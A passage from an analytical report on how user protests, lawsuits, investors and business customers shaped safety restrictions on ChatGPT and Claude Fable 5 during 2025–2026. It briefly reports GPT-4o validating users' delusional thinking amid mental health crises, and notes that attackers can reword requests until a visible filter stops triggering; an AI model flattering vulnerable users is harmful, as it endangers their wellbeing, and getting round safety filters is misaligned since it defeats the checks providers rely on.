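Liability raises the provider's cost of letting a harmful request through. In the worked example, a 1-in-5,000 chance that such a request leads to a $10 million settlement has an expected cost of $2,000, which cancels the gain from loosening restrictions. If reactance doubles the number of users who leave, the chance would have to be 1 in 2,500 to cancel the gain.

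Such lawsuits may be hard to win. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the standard economic view that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, and that anyone who escapes it will invest too little in prevention. It concludes that product-liability rules are difficult to apply to the provider of a defective model. In the United States, Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) says it is an open question how the law applies to generative AI. Even when a lawsuit succeeds, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that.

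Strict liability could lead providers to block too much, because they would have to pay for every harmful answer but not for blocking harmless requests. Users would then have more restrictions to resent.

Regulators can fine providers for harm or set a minimum safety standard for all of them. A common standard also prevents users from escaping the restriction by changing providers, which should lower the exit rate. In Tsoy's model, fines and minimum standards both increase investment in safety, though a standard that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) found that a weak standard can make products less safe. Tsoy does not find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of competition and bargaining between firms.

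Investors have reasons both to support restrictions and to oppose them. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it devoted 69,800 words to the risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One risk it listed was that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. Investors who have read this may be more patient with a restriction that costs some revenue. But disclosing a risk does not oblige a company to reduce it, and investors also want growth. A growth target like the one OpenAI set for ChatGPT gives managers a reason to care about every user who leaves.

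Employees who care about safety can object to a looser filter or resign over it. There is little evidence on how often this works. According to The State of AI, one employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety said the work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems would give its expert testers more power, if the company keeps that promise even when user data look good.

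Cautious business customers may be the strongest commercial reason for providers to keep restrictions, because a few of them can matter more than thousands of individual users. Advertisers have put similar pressure on social media companies. Madio and Quinn write that after Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, intending to relax its moderation, the world's largest media buyer classified the site as high-risk and several luxury brands paused their advertising or left. YouTube had earlier adopted a stricter policy after major brands withdrew.

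AI providers have similar customers in the firms that build products on their models. In the worked example, loosening restrictions saves $200,000 if reactance has no effect. A one-in-five chance of losing one $1 million contract over the extra harmful requests would cancel that saving.

Business customers differ in how strict they want a model's filters to be. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions may want a strict filter, while a drug company whose researchers keep triggering the biology filter may threaten to leave unless the provider loosens it. The provider could satisfy both by giving verified researchers wider access and keeping the strict setting for everyone else.

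## OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT after user backlash, 2025–2026

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI loosened some of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults and tightened others for teenagers. It gave in to some user protests and resisted others. After its own staff, advisers and investors objected, it also dropped the boldest loosening it had promised.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Effect on safety restrictions | Main objectors |
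|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back | None directly | Users |
| September 2025 | Sent sensitive messages to a different model | Added one | Users |
| October 2025 | Announced looser rules for adults, including erotica | Loosened some | Critics worried about children |
| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | None directly | Users |
| March 2026 | Shelved the erotica plan | Kept an existing one | Staff, advisers and investors, who opposed the plan |
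| August 2026 | Launched a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers | Added several | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Limited answers to teenagers about firearms | Added one | Unclear |

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). People were protesting on X within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

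Removing GPT-4o was a product change rather than a safety rule, since it did not forbid any request. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o partly for safety reasons. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times account that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The newspaper had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some users may have missed GPT-4o for the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

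OpenAI reversed its decision within days when users objected, even though the newer model was safer. The episode is weak evidence of how people react to a refusal, because these users had lost a whole model, including its tone and behavior, rather than the answer to a particular question.

Researchers have since looked for signs of reactance in the protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai also searched the posts for words about losing a choice, for rights-based protest (demands for choice, consent or a say in decisions) and for relational protest (expressions of grief or betrayal).

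| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implicitly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described the change as coercion were more than three times as likely to demand rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai calls this pattern "reactance-like". It fits the theory, but the 51.6% amounts to only 16 posts. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on her is already complaining about choice, so the two measures partly overlap. The 41 posts that mentioned a lost choice without the language of coercion demanded rights no more often than the rest. If any perceived loss of freedom were enough to cause reactance, we would expect them to do so more often.

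Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu classified the posts using an AI model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% how the model responded, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent; a post could give two reasons. Reactance, grief and lost use could all have contributed to these reasons, and no one in either study was asked how they felt.

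Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes how Altman and fans of GPT-5 attributed the criticism mainly to emotional attachment, although many critics stressed GPT-5's poor performance and their lost freedom to choose a model. A company that makes this mistake might respond by making the model's personality warmer when some of its customers want to be able to choose their model again.

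### The second removal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Wu found that #Keep4o posts peaked around that date, surpassing their August 2025 peak. This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. In a May document, the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking the company to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it as a "Legacy Tier".

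The second protest failed, although it was larger than the first, which had succeeded. This time OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, and users had had six months to try the alternatives. The company also faced several lawsuits by then over deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, which made a model known for flattering its users more of a liability. OpenAI has not explained how much any of these factors mattered.

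The protesters' own subscriptions are very unlikely to have decided either case. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's data correspond to roughly one user in 128,000. Their protest could threaten revenue only if many people who did not post agreed with them, or if the publicity put others off. They also showed little interest in leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, though people who had already moved to another chatbot had less reason to post.

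### Safety routing

The dispute of September 2025 did concern a safety restriction. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. On 2 September, it announced that, whichever model the user had selected, it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

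Later that month, users of GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X that OpenAI had seen "the strong reactions to 4o responses" and was testing a safety routing system (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, he wrote, the system might send a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

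Two features probably made routing more provoking than most fallbacks. The system overrode users' choice of GPT-4o, which they had picked from a menu only weeks after winning it back. Users also apparently had to ask which model was answering, whereas Anthropic later put a notice and a label on Fable 5's fallback answers. In a press release, the #keep4o community complained of "silent rerouting" to "Safety Models" without notice or consent. OpenAI had announced the policy weeks earlier, but users could not learn from the announcement which of their own messages were affected.

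In Wu's figures, 21% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing, safety mechanisms and other behavioural limits. Of these posts, 39% also complained that there was no equivalent alternative and 30% praised GPT-4o's way of responding. Only 15% appealed to users' rights, compared with 50% of the posts that demanded more control over the choice of model.

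Taken at face value, this means that most opponents of the interventions minded getting worse answers more than being overruled, which would be a response to lost usefulness rather than reactance. But Wu counted demands for control separately, so a user who was angry that OpenAI had overridden her choice may be in that group instead. Wu has also not yet tested how reliably the AI model classified the demands.

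In the explanation Willison quotes, Turley defended the routing system and offered no way to turn it off. The protest led OpenAI to explain how the routing worked, but not to remove it.

### The October relaxation

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and conceded that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. Adults would be able to give ChatGPT a friendlier personality, and from December those who verified their age could use it for erotica.

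This is OpenAI's clearest decision in this period to loosen safety restrictions while citing their drawbacks for users. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) also links the change to feedback that ChatGPT had become less expressive. Altman's phrase "less useful/enjoyable" describes lost use. He came closer to the language of reactance the next day, when he called erotica "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults", as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* reports. However, Altman's wording is poor evidence of what users felt.

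Whether the old restrictions were too broad depends on how many people needed them. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A restriction meant to protect them but applied to everybody would affect about 1,400 other people for each person at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because people prone to delusional thinking may make up 5% to 15% of the population. On those figures, the restriction would affect 6 to 19 others for each person at risk, and the case for loosening it would be much weaker.

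The announcement also provoked a backlash. Altman told critics of the erotica plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The businessman Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the age check and would push their children towards other chatbots (Fortune, 2025). Neither man offered figures, but if Cuban was right, a provider can lose customers by loosening a restriction as well as by imposing one.

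### The "Code Orange" memo

The New York Times account gives a rare view of what OpenAI's managers were telling staff in the same month. According to four employees with access to the company's internal messages:

- Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent announcement to all employees in October.
- He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".
- He told them that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users.
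- His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting does not establish that OpenAI relaxed its restrictions to reach the 5% target. They suggest a connection by writing that Altman was "ready to accommodate" unhappy users and that the company hoped greater control would keep them coming back. But they date the announcement only to October, so it may have come before or after Altman's post of the 14th, and they do not report that the memo called for looser restrictions. A chatbot can also fail to connect with users because its tone is cold, and a company can change the tone without changing a safety limit.

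Some evidence also supports Altman's explanation that the company had reduced the danger first. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found it much improved in simulated crisis conversations. Altman could have both believed that the restrictions were no longer necessary and wanted more users.

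If the four employees described the announcement accurately, the head of ChatGPT saw a safer model's weak appeal as a competitive problem, so OpenAI's incentive to please its users was explicit. Reactance may partly explain the weak appeal, but users had complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, which sounds more like disappointment or grief.

Users may have been wrong that ChatGPT became colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint by comparing generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, traced the difference to something other than empathy. If users misjudge what has changed, a provider may not satisfy them by giving them what they ask for.

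### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI first planned to allow erotica in December 2025, then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan without setting a new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The company had barred developers from using its models for adult content since 2021, after parting ways with Replika. Shelving the plan left a long-standing restriction in place.

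Some employees could not see how erotica served the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

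OpenAI had technical problems too. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which the engineers found hard to filter out. The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the system misclassifies 10% of people of any age. It would let 10 minors into the adult mode and wrongly shut out 90 adults. Admitting the minors creates legal and reputational risk, and the adults may well resent being classified as children.

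Altman's announcement had also given users a new reason to feel entitled to erotica, because he had publicly promised it on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The Next Web mentions no protest on the scale of #Keep4o when OpenAI withdrew the promise, perhaps because users had never had the feature.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that Altman, while promising adults more freedom, said OpenAI would put "safety over privacy and freedom for teenagers". In August 2026 the company launched a separate ChatGPT experience for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are placed in this experience automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

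The teen version has stronger safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings, and it reminds them to take breaks. If a teenager seems to be using it to avoid an assignment, it can steer them towards a study mode that guides them through the problem step by step. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

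Several of these features could provoke reactance. A 16-year-old who got quick answers to homework questions in July would get a reminder instead in August, and would know that adults still get the answers. But her parents may prefer ChatGPT because of the restriction, and they may be the ones who pay. If so, a provider that looks only at teenagers' complaints would misjudge how the restriction affects its revenue.

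Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can verify their age and ask ChatGPT to lift the protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). These users have to prove their age to regain what they had before.

OpenAI went further in November 2026 by tightening the limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about firearms. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Adds Stricter Limits For Teens Asking About Firearms*, reports that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". OpenAI is thus deliberately accepting false positives, much as Anthropic did with its safety margin for Fable 5, but only for an age group it had never promised more freedom.

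### User agency in the Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, three days before Chen's report, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

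Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, for example before she sends an angry email, but the decision remains hers. This bears on reactance because a chatbot that followed the advice would give users less reason to feel that it was trying to decide for them.

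The passage does not commit OpenAI to fewer refusals. Another of the five values is minimising harm, which includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and users can direct the model only within the limits that OpenAI and developers set. Mowshowitz finds that the document's red lines have not changed and considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

When OpenAI released the February 2025 version of the Spec, six months before #Keep4o, it already wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", so we cannot attribute the emphasis on agency to the protests either. The company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the new Spec describes.

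### Who set the limits

Users' complaints pushed OpenAI towards fewer restrictions for adults, but smaller groups could still determine how far it went. The families who sued gave OpenAI a reason to keep watching for signs of distress, regardless of what GPT-4o's admirers thought of the routing. Investors and advisers helped to stop the adult mode.

Loosening restrictions for adults also required new controls, because OpenAI had to determine which users were adults. Altman tied erotica to age-gating from the start. OpenAI went on to introduce age estimates and a teen version of ChatGPT, but not erotica. Some of the resentment that users once directed at ChatGPT's refusals may therefore shift to its age checks, especially among adults who fail them.

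Splitting users by age also suits the provider's incentives because it lets the company relax rules for the customers most likely to pay for their own subscriptions while showing courts, regulators and parents that it protects young people. This would make commercial sense even if no user felt reactance, since adults also want a more useful product. OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that dissatisfied users can influence a provider, but we can't tell from them how much of the dissatisfaction came from users feeling that their freedom was threatened.

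## Anthropic's changes to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that it admitted were stricter than ideal. Users and AI researchers protested, and over the next twelve weeks the company changed the safeguards three times. The protests clearly caused the first change, which made a hidden restriction visible. Their role in the later changes is less clear, because Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives before anyone complained about them.

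### The launch

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5's classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than an outright refusal.

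With earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work, so it diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Timing also affected the decision: a crude filter was ready in June, while waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by what Anthropic later estimated as weeks or months.

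Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. A programmer who never works on security or biology might not trigger them for months, whereas about half of the health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues asked triggered them. Even a low average rate can affect many people. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one. In practice, fallbacks probably cluster among people who work on the filtered subjects, so they affect fewer users but affect those users often.

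Anthropic treated requests about building frontier AI differently. According to Goldman, it disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes the model's risks and tests, that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. One example was setting up the infrastructure to train a large model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

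That figure is not directly comparable with the 5%, which counts sessions. A long session can contain dozens of requests, so the share of sessions with at least one weakened answer may have been well above 0.03%. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, and users could not check it because they could not see when the restriction applied. Anyone who got a poor answer while doing AI research with Fable 5 might therefore wonder whether the restriction was the cause. Many more people could suspect that it had affected them than it did affect.

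### Who objected, and to what

Critics began posting within hours of the release. They had three different complaints, and fixing one would not necessarily have resolved the others.

| Complaint | Some of those who made it | What would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block harmless requests | Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic | A more accurate filter |
| Anthropic hid a limit from its users | Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher; Dean Ball, a former White House adviser | A notice |
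| Anthropic decides who can use its best model for AI research | Jeremy Howard of Fast AI; Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher | Removing the limit, or applying it to Anthropic too |

Karpathy praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He was complaining about lost use, which he expected Anthropic to fix with tuning. Researchers also criticized the visible fallbacks, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

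Lambert was angrier, calling it "appalling" to have his access to leading models "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". He objected to both the loss and the secrecy. Fable 5 was a day old, so he had hardly got used to it, but he evidently felt entitled to use the best available model for his work. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it helped people who believe that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify a monopoly.

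Howard complained of favouritism, while Neyshabur mocked a model that would become "a bit dumb" when a scientist working on Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part of the project. He argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few companies slows science. These two complaints come closest to reactance because they are about who decides. They could equally express unfairness, or a practical worry about research the critics wanted done.

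None of these people is a typical customer, and nobody surveyed the customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that some cybersecurity specialists had the opposite concern, that the guardrails might be too weak. A company that listened only to its loudest critics on social media would have heard little from these specialists.

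### From a hidden limit to a visible one

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which the company promised that flagged requests about frontier AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. Developers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggests that giving a reason makes a refusal somewhat easier to accept, at least when refusals are rare.

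Anthropic kept the restriction, so a researcher who wanted Fable 5's help with training a large model still could not get it. The only difference was that she now knew she was not getting it. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of restrictions entirely would have been much better.

Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the limit. An attacker who can see when a filter triggers can keep rewording a request until it gets through. If the model only gives a worse answer, the attacker has to judge from its quality whether the filter triggered. A visible filter therefore has to withstand more probing, and building one that does takes time. A hidden filter can cover a narrower set of requests and produce fewer false positives. Anthropic wanted to ship quickly with very few false positives, so it hid the limit.

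Anthropic warned that making the limit visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. If so, the backlash led to a restriction that was more transparent but blocked more harmless requests, at least for a time. In this case, user anger did not simply push the provider towards looser rules.

Notices could also either reduce or increase reactance. A user who sees one no longer has to suspect deception, but each notice reminds her that Anthropic has limited what she can do.

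### The August biology update

According to HLTH (2026), Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after the launch because of temporary restrictions under US export controls, and had restored access by early July. Any figures on customers who left that summer are therefore hard to interpret, since some may have left because the model was unavailable rather than because of its filters.

Complaints about blocked biology requests continued after the model returned. One observer joked that Fable 5 still would not explain how babies are made. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking "became a running joke" and that users reported harmless requests stopping some sessions mid-task.

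On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier allows, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It then asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology would notice the biggest difference, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks.

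If the 85% reduction applied to Adiniaev and colleagues' questions, the filter would divert about 36 of the 500 instead of 243. But the reduction could be larger for these questions, because the update was meant to let through health questions from the public.

Total fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because the update did not change the filters for cybersecurity or distillation. How much less depends on what people use each product for. As a hypothetical example, if biology caused 60% of fallbacks in a general chat app and 10% in a programming tool, the update would remove 51% of all fallbacks in the chat app but only 8.5% in the programming tool. Programmers, who were among the most vocal critics of Fable 5, might have noticed hardly any change.

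Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design. Those requests went to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In August, Anthropic gave the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, including those for professional research that the filter still blocks. In September, it described the 85% as the fall in how often the filter stopped *harmless* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be roughly right only if professional research caused few of the original fallbacks, in which case most of the people the original filter stopped were asking ordinary questions.

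### The safety margin

Anthropic explained the update with a diagram that arranges requests along a line in four groups: clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use, and clearly harmful. Dual-use requests could help either a scientist or an attacker. The company wants to block the last two groups. If its classifier made no mistakes, the company could set the boundary exactly where the dual-use requests begin.

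Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets the boundary further towards the harmless end. The safety margin is the range of requests between this boundary and the first dual-use request.

Anthropic attributes the narrower margin after the August update to a better classifier, the equivalent of the more accurate filter in the earlier trade-off model. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" leaves open whether slightly more of these requests now get through than in June.

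### Cybersecurity and verified access

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September and brought the larger changes for programmers. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

Part of this came from a change in the rules rather than a better classifier. Fable 5.1 may now search source code for security flaws, but it still may not write programs that exploit them. Requests to scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model, as do requests for penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.

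Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, providers may have to keep improving their classifiers just to stop false positives from rising.

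The system card also defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Harmless requests inside the safety margin arguably don't count by that definition, since Anthropic blocks them on purpose. To users, these blocks look the same as any other mistake, so a provider could report fewer false positives without users noticing an equal improvement.

Anthropic's answer for professional biologists was verified access. At launch, it planned to admit some biomedical researchers to a trusted-access programme "in the coming weeks". In August, *Claude accelerates protein design* described such a programme as one of Anthropic's highest priorities, and later that month *expanding support for scientists* reported that Anthropic had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited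 to research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic runs the programme in partnership with the US government. In September only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a virologist in Denmark would have had to use an Opus model or a competitor's product.

A similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, relaxes the safeguards for organisations that defend systems they are authorised to protect. It originally covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that it would extend the scheme to Mythos.

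### Did the backlash cause the loosening?

When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1, it said the model addressed customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) linked the reduction in interventions to a major criticism from developers. The article gave no figures on lost customers, but Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes AI requests, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is some of the most direct evidence that Anthropic was losing business because of the safeguards. But it is one man's account, and a routing company benefits when customers spread their work over several models.

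Anthropic announced on launch day that it intended to narrow the filters, so customer feedback can't fully explain its changes to the safeguards. The useful comparison is between the changes the company made and those it had already said it would make.

| Change | Announced at launch? | Likely role of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit becomes visible | No | Decisive |
| Fewer biology fallbacks | Yes | May have affected the timing |
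| More precise cybersecurity filter | Yes | May have affected the timing |
| Searching code for security flaws allowed | Only as a general aim to narrow the filters | Possible, but Opus 5 already allowed it |
| Verified access for life scientists | Yes | Little sign of any |
| Business customers can avoid data retention | No | Probably large |

The last change concerned data retention, which had attracted less public attention than the filters. At launch, Anthropic required all data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. In September it let eligible business customers choose no retention until a new system, developed with more than 100 customers, could store the data on servers that the customers control. Anthropic had not promised this in June, and it gave up some of its monitoring before the replacement was ready. The change is therefore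 better evidence of commercial pressure than the improved filters are. That pressure probably had little to do with reactance, since banks and hospitals have practical and legal reasons to keep their data to themselves.

Anthropic's choices about which safeguards to loosen also fit risk better than they fit the volume of complaints, so quieting critics was probably not its only aim. It kept the restriction on frontier AI development, which caused the loudest protest. It also kept blocking biologists' research, although they could have been valuable customers, and their access programme took about eleven weeks to enrol its first participants. The largest improvement was for everyday health questions, which pose little danger.

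Complaints may still have sped up the improvements. They also help engineers, who need examples of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks, and Anthropic asked users to keep sending feedback. A complaint can therefore change a filter by supplying information, even if the company does not fear losing the user who sent it. To show that backlash sped up the August update, we would need to know when Anthropic originally planned to finish it.

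### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security keep up with development. The decision does not fit a simple story of a company giving in to its users.

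Separately, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

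In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that it knew were too broad, which frustrated the users who encountered them. When it faced a similar problem in November, it instead held back new models until the filters were better. If user backlash were the main influence on its decisions, we would expect it to release the next model as soon as possible and loosen the filters further.

However, holding back a new model bothers users much less than restricting one they already have. The models on sale stayed available, so users lost nothing, and Worchel and colleagues' cookie experiment suggests that people mind less about lacking something they never had. The pause therefore shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but not that it would keep a restriction that was driving customers away.

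Other groups were also pressing the company to be more careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been among its closest allies. Amodei argues that safe practices can help a company commercially, mainly by attracting recruits and sometimes by winning over customers, and that competitors then copy these practices. Share prices move for many reasons, but Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, so investors did not mark the company down that day for withholding a product.

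## Other providers, including restrictions that stayed despite protest

A list of safety restrictions that providers reversed after protests would make protest look more effective than it is, because reversals are more likely to make the news than restrictions that stay in place. Suppose users protest against 100 restrictions and providers withdraw 10 of them. If journalists report 8 of the 10 reversals but only 9 of the 90 protests that changed nothing, someone who collects the reports will find that 8 of 17 protests succeeded, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

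For a fairer sample, researchers could record every restriction that a group of providers introduced in a given year, then check later which ones were still in place. Release notes, the obvious source, are often too vague to help.

The cases of AI Dungeon, Stable Diffusion, Character.AI, Claude, Gemini and Grok are also a biased sample, since each became known through people's objections. But they include both restrictions that providers kept and restrictions they loosened, and they differ in who protested, how easily those people could switch providers and who else was pressuring the company.

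### Two early reversals

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model powered the game, found that some players were generating sexual content involving children. In April 2021 the game's developer, Latitude, then began testing a filter against such content. The filter made crude mistakes; even a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. Latitude's staff could then read the flagged private story.

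Players objected to the false positives, to strangers reading their stories and to the lack of warning. They cancelled subscriptions and left furious reviews. Reactance could explain some of this, but so could a wish for privacy, especially because a security researcher had just found a flaw that exposed private stories.

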